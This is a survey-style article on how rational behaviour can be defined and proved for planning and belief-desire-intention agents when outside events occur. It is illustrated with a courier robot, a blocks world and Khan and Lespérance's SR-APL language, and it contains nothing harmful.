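# Rational behaviour in environments with unpredictable outside events

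## The question and the terms needed to state it

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, behaviour is rational if it makes sense given what an agent wants and knows. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a delivery robot, a program that books meetings, or a person running errands. What it tries to bring about is its goal, and everything outside the agent is its environment. The agent's actions can change the environment, but so can outside events, which the agent neither causes nor controls, such as a road closing for repairs. The technical literature calls these events exogenous actions.

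Planning has a clear definition when nothing happens except what the agent does. In *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter describe the classical planning task as finding a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from start to finish and that leaves the goal true at the end. Once outside events can intervene, the same sequence may miss the goal even if the agent carries it out correctly. In *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* (2011), Khan and Lespérance proved that their programmed agents behave rationally, but only for worlds without outside events. They remarked that with such events it is "not obvious what rational behavior means". A proof that an agent behaves rationally in such a world therefore first needs a definition of rational behaviour there.

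### Histories, actions and strategies

Much of the work on this question uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing a changing world. A situation is a history, the ordered list of all actions that have occurred since the start. If a robot starts by picking up a parcel, then walks to a door and puts the parcel down, the resulting situation consists of those three actions in that order. *do(a, s)* is the situation that results when action *a* occurs in situation *s*. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to be possible, and further axioms specify what the action changes.

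The language represents an outside event as an action performed by somebody or something other than the agent. Fritz and McIlraith (2012), in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, divide actions into those that the agent can perform and those that can happen at any time, even while the agent is still planning. Such events affect what an agent knows as well as what it can do. If the agent has to allow for any number of unseen events at every step, it loses its knowledge of anything those events could alter until it looks again. Lespérance and colleagues concede that this would probably leave agents in general with too little knowledge.

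Another way of modelling the outside world ties each event to something the agent does. De Giacomo and Lespérance, in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, give the example of a robot that tries to lift a block off a stack. The robot may end up holding the block, or the block may fall on the table or stay where it was. The robot chooses the action, the environment's reaction determines the outcome, and the two together make one step of the history. Whenever an action's preconditions hold, at least one reaction must exist, so the environment can make the action fail but cannot prevent the agent from performing it. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) applies the same approach to a traveller whose routes open and close. After the traveller checks the routes, the environment may open or close any number of them, but it cannot both open and close the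 same one.

A strategy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from the history so far. The action can depend on the whole history, not just the present state. For example, a robot may try a closed door again after four failures but go elsewhere after the fifth, although nothing about the door has changed. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), which concerns the automatic construction of strategies, defines an environment strategy as a function from the agent's actions so far to the next reaction, meaning the outside event or outcome that follows. The environment doesn't need to have a purpose, so it can be weather or traffic. One agent strategy and one environment strategy together produce exactly one course of events. An agent strategy guarantees the goal if it reaches the goal in every course of events that the model allows.

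### The courier

A courier robot must reach town B. In each round, it commits to one of four actions before the outside world determines the outcome. The robot knows these rules and sees everything that happens.

| Action | What may follow | Where that leaves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Try the door | The door opens | In B |
| | The door slams | Where it was, free to choose again |
| Cross the bridge | The bridge holds | In B |
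| | The bridge collapses | Stranded for good |
| Wait | Nothing changes | Where it was, free to choose again |
| Drive into the ditch | No way out | Stranded for good |

No strategy guarantees that the robot will arrive. Suppose the environment's strategy is to slam the door at every attempt and collapse the bridge whenever the robot drives onto it. This one strategy defeats every strategy the robot could follow. A robot that ever drives onto the bridge or into the ditch is stuck from then on, and a robot that does neither spends every round waiting or facing a closed door.

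De Giacomo and Lespérance define what an agent can force in a way that allows a direct calculation. The calculation starts with the set of situations in which the goal holds. It then adds every situation in which the agent has some action that leads into the set under every possible reaction, and repeats this step until no new situation qualifies. The agent can force its goal from exactly the situations in the final set. If the courier's bridge were certain to hold, the first pass would add the starting situation. In fact the starting situation is never added, because trying the door may leave the robot where it was, crossing the bridge may strand it, waiting changes nothing, and the ditch is a dead end.

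None of this makes the trip hopeless. The door may open at the first attempt, and the bridge may hold.

### How outside events defeat an agent

If outside events can occur at any time, an agent may never get a turn, so the model has to allow for a history made up only of outside events unless a further assumption rules it out. The courier always gets a turn because every round begins with its own choice. The models of De Giacomo and Lespérance also guarantee the agent a turn, because every reaction in them follows an action.

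Fritz and McIlraith describe a practical version of the problem. A football-playing robot may receive ten sensor readings a second, and while it works out how to score, the ball rolls away. If it starts planning afresh after every change, it may never complete a plan. They propose repairing the existing plan instead, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the change. If planning takes ten seconds and the first repair takes eight, less changes during the repair than during the planning, so the next repair may take only six, and so on until the robot catches up. Whether an agent gets to act can therefore depend on its own speed as well as on its environment.

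An agent may also get its turn every time and find every attempt blocked. For example, the door may slam every time the courier robot tries it, forever. The robot then never reaches B, although it could still do so at every point in the history because no single slam does lasting harm.

Finally, a single event may put the agent in a trap, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does. The courier can enter a trap through an action that might have worked (the bridge) or one that could not have worked (the ditch). In other worlds, the agent can become trapped without acting, for example if a landslide buries the only road to a town while the robot waits.

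### Fair turns and fair outcomes

Researchers often exclude some of these defeats by assumption. One such assumption, fair turns, is that outside events never permanently prevent the agent from acting. Khan and Lespérance mean this when they mention a "fair environment" that gives the agent a chance to perform actions.

Researchers who study concurrent programs have examined closely related ideas. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) discusses a program with two threads, one of which would set a number *y* to zero while the other keeps adding one to *y* as long as *y* is positive. If every step goes to the counting thread, *y* grows for ever and the other thread never runs. Weak fairness rules out that run because it requires any task that stays possible without interruption to occur eventually. Strong fairness also requires this of any task that keeps becoming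 possible again after interruptions. The difference matters to an agent whose opportunities come and go, because under weak fairness alone, a gate that shuts for a moment every so often could keep the agent out for ever.

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* defines the agent language GOAL, which has weak fairness built in, so every action comes up for execution infinitely often. But an action may not be possible when it comes up, and then the step changes nothing.

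Under the fair outcomes assumption, an action that the agent tries infinitely often in the same state has each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, call this state-action fairness and define it on histories. If *s′* is a possible result of action *a* in state *s*, and the pair (*s*, *a*) occurs infinitely often in a history, then the triple (*s*, *a*, *s′*) must also occur infinitely often in that history.

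This assumption rules out a door that slams on the courier forever, but it sets no deadline for the door to open. A door that slams a million times and then opens satisfies the definition, so no finite run of slams could show the assumption to be false. Aminof and colleagues note that an action repeated under this assumption eventually fails, just as it eventually succeeds. A robot that had to cross the courier's bridge every day forever would one day be on it when it collapsed.

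Fair turns rules out the case where the agent never gets to act, and fair outcomes rules out the case where its attempts are blocked forever. Neither assumption rules out traps, because both constrain only what goes on forever, and a trap needs to happen only once. If the bridge collapses under the courier, the courier can't try to cross again, so fair outcomes has no further attempts to apply to.

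### Three standards of rationality

In the literature on agent programming, "rational" mostly means coherent. An agent is coherent if its knowledge, goals, plans and actions are consistent with one another, whatever the result. Khan and Lespérance require that the agent know of at least one possible course of actions that would achieve all its adopted goals and complete all its adopted plans. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) say that they take the notion from this literature, not from game theory, and that it refers to reasonable constraints on how beliefs, goals and intentions interact. In their example, two players compete for a piece of gold, which the winner must bring to a depot. A player acts rationally if every move follows one of its own plans for a goal it still has, given what it believes. A player with no plan for picking up gold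 may well lose, but it can still be rational under this definition.

A courier robot that knows what the ditch does cannot coherently intend to reach B and drive into the ditch. Coherence does not favour either the door or the bridge, since each might lead to B. Any single round of waiting is consistent with arriving later, so a robot that waits for ever would pass a test that examined one step at a time.

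Success is a more demanding standard. It requires that a rational agent reach its goal, or at least that there be a theorem stating conditions under which it will. Without further assumptions, none of the courier's strategies can meet this standard, so it cannot distinguish between them. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, makes this criticism of the classical theory of games on graphs. In that theory, a good strategy must win from every position where a win can be forced, and all strategies count as equally good from every other position. Taking the ditch would therefore count as no worse than anything else the courier could do.

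Assumptions about the environment can make the success standard achievable, but the guarantee then holds only if the assumptions do. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), on planning for actions with several possible outcomes, treats fairness as a decision about which courses of events count as possible, and a plan has to succeed only in those. Van Glabbeek and Höfner write that if the system does not behave fairly, "all bets are off", and they warn that a fairness assumption may be far-fetched.

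The remaining standard compares a strategy with the alternatives. Faella describes a game in which a player must return to a certain position infinitely often but can never guarantee this, however many times it has already returned. Each time, it can either try for another return or give up, and Faella finds it intuitively better to keep trying. His practical reasons are that the opponent may move at random or even help, and that models often give the environment more power than it has. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) states that a good strategy should behave rationally in the sense that it does not "give up".

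That is closer to how game theorists use the word. They generally formalise rationality through solution concepts, which are rules that pick out the strategies sensible players would choose given what the others may do. An agent whose beliefs and plans are fully consistent can still fail to be rational in this sense if a better strategy was available.

We also need a criterion for comparing strategies. One strategy dominates another if it reaches the goal in every case where the other does and in at least one more. Strategies can also be compared by their probability of success, or by how far their results fall short of the best that any alternative would have obtained. If the door has slammed forty times and the robot has not yet tried the bridge, the description of the courier's world does not determine which it should try next.

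## A programming language whose rationality proofs exclude outside events

Khan and Lespérance prove theorems about agents written in SR-APL (Simple Rational Agent Programming Language), which they presented in 2011. Khan (2018) revised the language's definitions and theorems in his doctoral thesis, *Rational Agents*. SR-APL is a belief-desire-intention language, in which a programmer describes an agent by what it knows, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. Rationality here means coherence between these. The language has a rule for outside events, but most of the theorems about its agents cover only the case in which no such event ever occurs.

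### Two towers from four blocks

Khan and Lespérance start with a failure that can occur without outside events. Four blocks, coloured blue, yellow, green and red, stand on a table. The agent can move a block from the table onto another block if nothing is on top of either, but it cannot take a block down again. It has two goals. At some point the green block must stand on a block that is not yellow (the green tower), and at some point the blue block must stand on a block that is not red (the blue tower). In both towers, the lower block must be on the table.

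The agent also has a plan library, a set of rules that match goals with plans. The rule for the green tower applies if the agent knows of a green block and another block that isn't yellow, both on the table with nothing on them. Its plan is to put the green block on the other one. The rule for the blue tower works the same way.

An agent in a typical language of this family picks a plan for each goal without checking it against its other plans. It may adopt "blue on green" for the blue tower and "green on blue" for the green tower. Either plan would be sensible alone. But once the agent carries out "blue on green", the blue block covers the green block, which can never move again. The agent can then no longer build the green tower, although it knew everything about the blocks and nobody interfered.

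The only pair of plans that works is to put green on red and blue on yellow. If green goes on blue, the blue block is stuck. If blue goes on yellow and green then goes on blue, the green block stands on a block that is no longer on the table. A programmer could add conditions to each rule to exclude the bad pairs, but Khan and Lespérance consider this an excessive burden and want the agent to do the reasoning. They point out that irreversible steps are common in practice, for instance in errands with a deadline or deliveries on a limited battery.

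### Goals in order of priority

An SR-APL agent holds its goals at numbered priority levels, with 0 the highest. In the example, the green tower is at level 0 and the blue tower at level 1. Goals apply to whole futures, called paths, which are infinite sequences of situations where each situation results from an action that was possible in the one before. Each level has a set of paths on which its goal comes true.

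*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) defines how an agent chooses which goals to pursue when they may conflict. The agent starts with the paths that are possible as far as it knows and keeps those that satisfy the goal at level 0, the highest priority. It then keeps those that also satisfy level 1, and so on down, skipping any level that would leave no paths. Whatever holds on all the remaining paths is a chosen goal, which is the theory's version of an intention. In the paper's example, an agent wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, to get a doctorate at some point, and always to be happy. It knows that a doctorate is incompatible with the other two goals, so it chooses wealth and happiness.

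In this 2010 version, the agent keeps the goals it has skipped. If it goes bankrupt, permanent wealth becomes impossible, so the agent chooses the doctorate and sets happiness aside. Khan considers such agents a poor basis for a programming language, because recomputing their intentions takes a lot of effort and programmers find them hard to predict. SR-APL instead uses a "committed" variant. The agent's initial goals must all be compatible, it may not adopt a goal that conflicts with its chosen goals, and it permanently drops any goal that becomes impossible or starts to conflict with a higher-priority one.

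Plans go into the same hierarchy. When the agent adopts a plan σ, it acquires the goal of carrying out at least σ, which Khan defines as follows:

DoAL(σ, s, s′) = Do(σ ‖ (πa. Agent(a) = agt?; a)\*, s, s′)

Do(…, s, s′) means that a program can run from situation *s* and finish in situation *s′*. The sign ‖ means that two programs run with their actions interleaved. The starred part stands for any number of additional actions *a*, and the test Agent(*a*) = *agt* requires the agent itself to perform all of them. Without these additional actions, the agent could not work on two plans at once, since each plan would have to finish before anything else happened.

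The definition alone would let the agent procrastinate by inserting pointless actions between the steps of its plans. SR-APL therefore keeps a list of adopted plans, and every ordinary action the agent performs must come from one of those plans.

### The five rules

A running agent changes through five rules. Khan writes them as formal transitions, which come down to this:

| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
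|---|---|---|
| Select | The library has a plan for a goal that has none yet, the agent knows that the plan's condition holds, and the plan is compatible with its chosen goals | The plan joins both the goal hierarchy and the list |
| Step | The agent knows that a plan on the list can take its next action, the plan is still a goal, and the agent does not intend to avoid the action | The agent performs the action |
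| Outside event | The event is possible | The event occurs, and the agent updates its knowledge and goals but not its list |
| Clean | A plan on the list is no longer a goal | The plan leaves the list |
| Repair | No plan on the list can continue, although all of them are still goals, and the agent knows of actions of its own that would unblock one | Those actions join the list and enter the hierarchy at the lowest priority |

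The select rule prevents the failure with the blocks. No path on which the agent puts blue on green contains both towers, so the agent can't adopt that plan even before it has chosen another.

The compatibility check is deliberately weak. It requires only that the agent's plans be jointly achievable with the help of additional actions. Khan chose this because a plan may contain a subgoal for which the agent has no plan yet. In a second example, the agent wants a tower of three blocks. It plans to adopt the green tower as a subgoal, wait until that tower stands, and then put the yellow block on top. Until the agent selects a plan for the green tower, the list contains no complete way to build the three-block tower, so a stricter check would reject a good plan.

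The weak check can let the agent get stuck. Suppose the agent has two plans of one action each, *a* and *b*, and doing *b* makes *a* impossible until the agent performs a third action, *r*. The check allows it to start with *b*, because *b*, *r*, *a* is a possible sequence. The agent then cannot do *a*, so the repair rule makes it adopt *r*. The same rule can serve as a simple planner. If the library's only plan for a goal is to wait for the goal to come true, the agent gets stuck at once and looks for actions that would achieve it.

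Khan argues that an agent with complete information can always find a repair. If no additional actions could make its plans work together, the goal axioms would already have removed one of the plans.

### What the proofs establish

The axiom ∀*a*. ¬Exo(*a*) excludes outside events. It means that no action is exogenous, so the outside-event rule never applies.

A run is a sequence of rule applications from the starting situation. It is complete if it is finite and no rule applies at the end. For the four-block agent, Khan proves that a complete run exists, that every complete run ends with both towers built and all plans finished, and that no run goes on for ever. The proof goes through the six possible orders in which the agent can adopt and carry out its two plans, since it must adopt each plan before carrying it out. The agent with the three-block tower has two possible runs, one with green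 on red and one with green on blue, and both succeed.

These success results cover only two small examples. The theorems about SR-APL agents in general concern coherence. Under the axiom, the agent's knowledge is always consistent, and so are its chosen goals. Its list of plans also always agrees with its goal hierarchy, under conditions that changed between 2011 and 2018.

Another theorem shows that, during a run, the agent never performs an action that it intends not to perform. If the action comes from a plan, the agent intends to carry out that plan and knows that the action is a possible next step. If the action is adopting a goal, the agent does not already intend the opposite. These results do not imply that every SR-APL agent reaches its goals, even if nothing disturbs it.

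### The reasons for the axiom

Khan introduces the axiom by saying that even the best plans can fail when arbitrary outside events are possible. He leaves such events out because the framework would need further assumptions, such as fair turns, and because it is unclear what rational behaviour would mean. He defers the matter to future work, but does not include it in the list of future work in his closing chapter. *SR-APL*, a two-page summary of the language by Khan and Lespérance, mentions only the second reason.

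In the underlying theory of goals, Khan and Lespérance assume that the agent learns of every action that occurs, including outside events. An SR-APL agent therefore notices each outside event as soon as it happens, so the difficulty does not come from hidden information.

Fairness is a technical problem that another axiom could solve. If it were the only obstacle, the theorems should hold again when outside events are possible and the agent is guaranteed its turns. Two small additions to the blocks world are enough to test this.

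### A bell that can always ring

Suppose a bell in the next room can ring at any time. Its ringing moves no blocks and gives the agent no information about them. The outside-event rule now applies in every situation, so a run can never reach a point where no rule applies.

All three results about the four-block agent are affected. The proposition that a complete run exists is now false. The proposition that every complete run ends with both towers built is still true, but only because there are no complete runs. The proposition that no run goes on for ever is also false, because the bell may ring again and again.

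Part of this trouble comes from how a complete run is defined. An agent that has built both towers and has nothing left to do still counts as unfinished, because the bell might ring. An easy fix would be to call a run complete once none of the agent's own rules applies. Requiring fair turns would exclude the run in which the bell rings forever and the agent never acts. One might then expect the agent to finish, since the bell doesn't affect the blocks.

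But the definition of DoAL creates another problem, because the additional actions it allows must all be the agent's own. The goal of carrying out a plan is therefore satisfied only on paths where the agent finishes the plan before anybody or anything else acts. Suppose the agent has adopted "green on red" and the bell rings before the agent moves the block. No path at that level of the hierarchy has the bell ringing next, so none remain. Khan's axioms treat a level with no remaining paths as a goal that has become impossible and replace it with a trivial one. The clean rule then removes the plan from the list.

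The green tower has its own level and survives, so the agent can select the plan again, and the bell can ring again. Adopting a plan counts as an action in SR-APL, so an agent that keeps adopting the plan and losing it to the bell gets infinitely many turns. This satisfies the assumption of fair turns even though the agent never touches a block.

Khan evidently did not intend this, because in discussing the repair rule he describes an event that blocks a plan but leaves it among the agent's goals, so that the agent can repair it. Under the definition as written, this can happen only if the plan could already end without another action.

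DoAL could be corrected by letting anyone perform the additional actions, and the plan would then survive the bell. However, Khan's argument that a fully informed agent can always repair its plans relies on those actions being the agent's own. Under the wider definition, the only repair might be an action that another agent would have to take.

### A stranger at the table

A bell does not stop the agent from reaching its goals. Suppose, however, that a stranger can also stack blocks and puts the red block on the green one before the agent has moved anything. Nobody can take blocks down, so the green block can never be stacked on another and the green tower is permanently impossible. The agent is in a trap with respect to its more important goal, even if turns are fair.

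The agent's behaviour remains coherent. The axioms remove the green tower from its goals, the clean rule removes any plan for it, and the agent can still put blue on yellow.

The agent's earlier choice of order might still be open to criticism, though. Without outside events, the six orders in which it can build its towers are equally good, since all of them succeed, but some give a stranger more chances to interfere. Suppose a stranger can move once before each of the agent's actions. If the agent adopts and carries out the plan for the green tower first, the tower is finished after two actions, and the stranger has two chances to ruin it. If the agent deals with the blue tower first, the green tower is finished only after four actions, and the stranger has four chances. SR-APL allows both orders, because its step rule can take any plan on the list, whatever its priority.

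The possibility of outside help weakens the check on plans further. Suppose the stranger can also lift blocks back onto the table, which the agent still can't do. The select rule requires only that some path contain the plan and all the agent's chosen goals, and paths may include outside events. On one such path, the agent puts blue on green, which completes the blue tower. The stranger then takes the blue block off, and the agent puts green on red. The agent may therefore adopt "blue on green" and carry it out, even though this blocks its higher-priority goal unless the stranger removes the blue block. The same move left the agent in the original example stuck. The agent still can't hold "green on blue" at the same time, because it would have to complete both plans through its own actions.

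The theory treats a stranger who tidies up every minute the same as one who might do so once in a century, because the check requires only that the path be possible. When the agent is the only one acting, it could bring about a path that contains all its goals itself, at least if it knows enough. Once others can act, such a path may depend on luck, so coherence has much less to do with success.

Outside events also make the two kinds of agent that Khan and Lespérance designed behave differently. In the earlier world where nobody can lift blocks, if the stranger puts red on yellow before the agent has adopted a plan, the agent can still put green on blue or blue on green, but it can no longer have both towers. An SR-APL agent permanently loses the lower-priority goal, the blue tower. If the stranger then glues the green block to the table, the green tower becomes impossible, but putting blue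 on green would still make a blue tower. The SR-APL agent has no goals left and does nothing, whereas an agent of the 2010 kind would have kept the blue tower in reserve and could now pursue it.

Both agents are coherent throughout, so coherence is no basis for choosing between them. Khan chose the committed variant because it is more predictable and requires less reasoning, though he acknowledges that its agents are somewhat overcommitted. He suggests a hybrid that reconsiders its goals under specific conditions. How often those conditions arise would depend on what happens in the environment.

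Helpful outside events also pose a difficulty. Khan notes that his theory doesn't make an agent give up a subgoal when something else fulfils the parent goal. An agent that wants milk and has adopted the subgoal of getting to the shop would keep that subgoal after a neighbour brought the milk. He expects that this problem can be solved with some effort for goals to be achieved once, but finds it much harder for goals about how things should go over time.

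### The coherence results without the axiom

Outside events affect several of the general theorems less than they affect the results about the towers. The theorem that knowledge and chosen goals contain no contradictions doesn't use the axiom, although Khan presents it in a part of the thesis that sets outside events aside. His proof covers every situation that possible actions can lead to, whoever performs them. What the agent knows is always true, because it always considers the actual situation possible. Its chosen goals are consistent because the procedure for choosing them never ends with an empty set of paths.

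This is a modest result, because the agent stays consistent by dropping whatever no longer fits. If outside events ruined all its goals, it would be left with only trivial goals and still satisfy the theorem.

Khan also proves, again without the axiom, that an agent that wants to achieve something eventually keeps that goal after an action if it knows that it has not achieved it yet, the action does not drop a goal or give the agent new information, and the agent does not intend that the action not happen next. The proof covers outside events as well as the agent's own actions. A bell ringing before the agent has adopted any plans meets these conditions, so the agent keeps both tower goals. A stranger putting red on green does not, because the agent's goal of a green tower already excludes that event.

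The theorem about individual actions, as worded, fails without the axiom. It states that, for every action in a run, the agent did not intend the action not to happen. An agent that has adopted "green on red" intends to finish before anyone else acts, so a ringing bell contradicts its intentions, though the agent is hardly at fault.

Khan's proof still works if the theorem is restricted to what the agent itself does. The select, step and repair rules all check the relevant condition in the current situation immediately before the agent acts, and in the model nothing can happen between the check and the action. So whether the agent or someone else brought the situation about, the agent still acts only on plans it intends to carry out and adopts only goals it does not intend to prevent.

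The theorem therefore still excludes an agent that acts against its own intentions, but not one that keeps adopting the same plan between rings of the bell, or one that puts blue on green and waits for a stranger to remove it. Each action of these two agents passes the check, and the failure is visible only over the whole run.

### The narrower theorem and the conjecture

The agreement between the list of plans and the goal hierarchy is more fragile. The two agree if every plan on the list is also one of the agent's chosen goals, in the sense of DoAL. In 2011 Khan and Lespérance stated a theorem for all complete runs without outside events. In these runs, the list and the hierarchy agree whenever an action follows. If they disagree, the clean rule eventually restores agreement, and they agree at the end of the run.

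Khan proves a narrower result in the thesis, still excluding outside events but also excluding any action that gives the agent new knowledge, such as looking at a sensor or receiving a message. Such an action may reveal that one of the agent's plans conflicts with a more important one. The less important plan then disappears from the hierarchy but remains on the list.

Khan also excludes runs in which the agent takes an action that could be the next step of two different plans. Suppose one plan is to unlock the shed and fetch the ladder, and another is to unlock the shed and fetch the spade. If the agent unlocks the shed as part of the ladder plan, the spade plan on its list still begins with unlocking the shed. In the hierarchy, however, the same action may count towards both plans, so the agent would only need to fetch the spade to complete the spade plan. The list and the hierarchy then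 no longer describe the same commitment. Khan suggests labelling each action with the plan it belongs to, but leaves this to future work.

Within these limits, his result is stronger than the earlier one. The list and the hierarchy agree at every point, including in runs that never end, and the agent never needs the clean rule.

Outside events can make the hierarchy and the list disagree. If the agent has adopted "green on red" and the stranger then puts red on green, the plan disappears from the hierarchy but stays on the list until the agent cleans it up. Khan conjectures, but does not prove, that in complete runs the clean rule eventually restores agreement, even with outside events and actions that bring new knowledge. The 2011 paper had included the same claim in its theorem for actions that bring new knowledge.

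A simple argument supports the conjecture. The list is finite, and each use of the clean rule shortens it. The clean rule takes priority over selecting plans and acting on them, so no new plans join the list meanwhile. If outside events leave the agent enough time, and the theory determines whether each plan is still a goal, the list and the hierarchy should agree again after a limited number of steps.

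The restriction to complete runs is a bigger problem. A world with a bell that can always ring has no complete runs, so the conjecture is true there whatever the agent does. A useful version would have to cover runs that never end and assume in some form that the agent gets its turns. Even then, it would show only that the agent stops listing plans it has lost, and the agent could still lose all of them.

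### Later work

*Recent Publications by Shakil M. Khan* lists his papers up to April 2024. The titles after the thesis mostly concern causes and explanations, such as how an agent can know why something happened and how to explain an agent's behaviour by its root causes. Neither SR-APL nor rational behaviour under outside events appears in any title.

Lespérance and De Giacomo have worked on the environment's side of the problem in the nondeterministic situation calculus. Their test of what an agent can force would rule out the agent that puts blue on green in the hope of a helpful stranger, since the stranger might never come. The test doesn't define rational behaviour for an agent that can't force its goal, such as one whose green block a stranger could cover before its first move.

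## Theorems that intentions are eventually achieved

Khan's general theorems about SR-APL agents concern coherence, whereas a success theorem gives conditions under which an agent eventually achieves what it intends. The best-known success theorems date from the early 1990s. Their logics have no axiom like Khan's that excludes outside events, so any guarantee of success must depend on an assumption about the environment introduced in some other way.

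### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), based their account of intention on the persistent goal, a goal that an agent gives up only for certain reasons. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that explains and revises their theory, gives the definition for an agent *x* and a condition *p*. In slightly simplified notation, P-GOAL(x, p) has three parts:

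- The agent wants *p* to come true later: GOAL(x, LATER p).
- It believes that *p* is false now: BEL(x, ¬p).
- It keeps this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true, which is what □¬p means: BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever comes true, A has come true by then. If B never comes true, the condition holds automatically.

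A courier with the persistent goal of being in B therefore can't give up just because the door has slammed forty times. It has to keep trying until it believes that it is in B or that it will never get there.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Under this definition, the courier can't intend to try the door again immediately after deliberately trying it. It believes that it has just tried the door, and a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true.

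Munindar Singh raised this objection in a 1992 critique of the theory. Creel answers it by linking the intention to a result. In one of his examples, an agent jumps for a ledge, misses and jumps again. The agent can intend the second jump because it intends to catch the ledge, which the first jump did not achieve. Similarly, the courier can intend to try the door and get through.

### How persistence leads to success

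Cohen and Levesque's success theorem has three premises:

P-GOAL(x, p) ∧ □COMPETENT(x, p) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)) → ◇p

The theorem applies to an agent that has *p* as a persistent goal and is always competent about *p*, meaning that whenever it believes *p*, *p* is true. Before dropping the goal, the agent also does not come to believe that *p* will never happen. Under the theory's "no infinite persistence" axiom, the agent eventually drops the goal. The conclusion, ◇p, is that *p* comes true at some point.

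The theorem follows from these definitions in four steps:

1. By the axiom, there is a time at which the agent no longer has the goal.
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, the agent has by then believed either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.
3. The premise about impossibility excludes the belief that *p* will never be true, so the agent has believed that *p* is true.
4. The agent is competent about *p*, so *p* was true when the agent believed it.

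The formula for the premise about impossibility already includes the first step. BEFORE holds automatically if the agent never drops the goal, so its negation implies that the agent drops it. The proof therefore needs the assumption that no goal lasts forever, either as an axiom or as part of this premise.

None of the steps involves an action. Singh illustrated the problem with Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor. Suppose that Singh has the persistent goal that Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and he would never wrongly believe that Kohl was already there. By the theorem, Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man tries to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

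The axiom that no agent keeps a goal forever is about the agent, but through it the theory also assumes that the environment behaves well. A persistent goal can end only when the agent believes that *p* is true or will never be true. If the agent never gives up hope, the axiom requires it to come to believe *p*, and competence then requires *p* to be true. Together with the definition, the axiom therefore excludes every course of events in which Kohl stays at home and Singh stays hopeful.

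Suppose the door slams every time the courier tries it, and the courier keeps trying forever. The courier sees where it is, so it never wrongly believes that it is in B. It also knows that the door might open next time, so it never concludes that it won't arrive. It therefore keeps its goal forever, which violates the axiom. If the courier instead gives up after forty slams while still thinking that it might arrive, the axiom holds for that goal, but the goal was never persistent.

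The courier can't find out in advance whether the axiom will hold, because after forty slams it has seen the same events whether the door is about to open or will never open. Agents in this logic believe every valid formula, including the axioms, and Cohen and Levesque define knowledge as true belief. By that definition, the courier would know that its goal will end, but nothing it has seen would support the belief. Creel adds that an agent may be wrong about its own commitments, because it need not be aware of the condition on when it may drop them.

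Persistence of this kind can also be unreasonable. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises he doesn't want to do the training. Joe has not reached Mars and does not believe it is impossible. Cohen and Levesque also let an agent drop an intention when its reason for having it no longer applies, but Joe's reason, to be remembered as a pioneer of space travel, may still apply.

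Singh proposes that an agent decide at the start how much effort an intention is worth, and reconsider it only after putting in considerably more than that. It would be sensible for the courier to limit its attempts at the door this way. However, a courier that can give up after a set amount of effort no longer has a persistent goal, so the success theorem does not apply to it.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

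Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goals, and do not define it through persistence. They represent each world the agent considers possible as a tree with a single past and a branching future. Something is "optional" if it holds on at least one path from the present, and "inevitable" if it holds on all of them. The environment determines whether an attempted action succeeds or fails. When the courier tries the door, one branch leads to B and another leaves the courier where it was.

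The agent may adopt only goals that satisfy a condition called strong realism. Every world the agent believes possible must contain at least one path on which it achieves the goal. The goal need not be attainable whatever happens, and Rao and Georgeff point out that the agent need not believe it will ever reach the point where the goal is true. The path may also depend on what other agents do, including help from a stranger, as in SR-APL's check on plans.

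The courier can adopt the goal of being in B because there is a path on which the door opens. But if it thought someone might have welded the door shut and removed the bridge, one of the worlds it believed possible would contain no path to B, and strong realism would rule out the goal. Cohen and Levesque's weaker condition would allow the goal, because it requires only that the worlds in which the agent achieves its goals be among those it believes possible.

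Whether the courier can have its goal therefore depends on how the model represents outside events. If slams are branches within one tree, the courier can have the goal. Rao and Georgeff also compare their worlds to the outcomes at a chance node in a decision tree. A modeller who follows this comparison could give the courier one world in which the door opens and another in which it always slams and the bridge always collapses. The second world contains no path to B, so the courier could not adopt the goal, although the physical situation would be the same.

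Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which differ in when the agent may drop an intention. They prove a theorem for each:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Additional premise of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | None |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | It believes success is possible until it believes it has succeeded |
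| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | It keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded |

In each case, the conclusion is that the agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that real agents can hardly meet this condition, since it covers beliefs about the future, and they suggest restricting it to beliefs about the present or about basic actions.

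All three proofs use an axiom of "no infinite deferral", which requires every intention to end eventually on every path. The proof for the blindly committed agent is short. Under this logic's definition of "until", the agent either keeps its intention forever or comes to believe that it has succeeded. The axiom rules out the first possibility, so the agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded.

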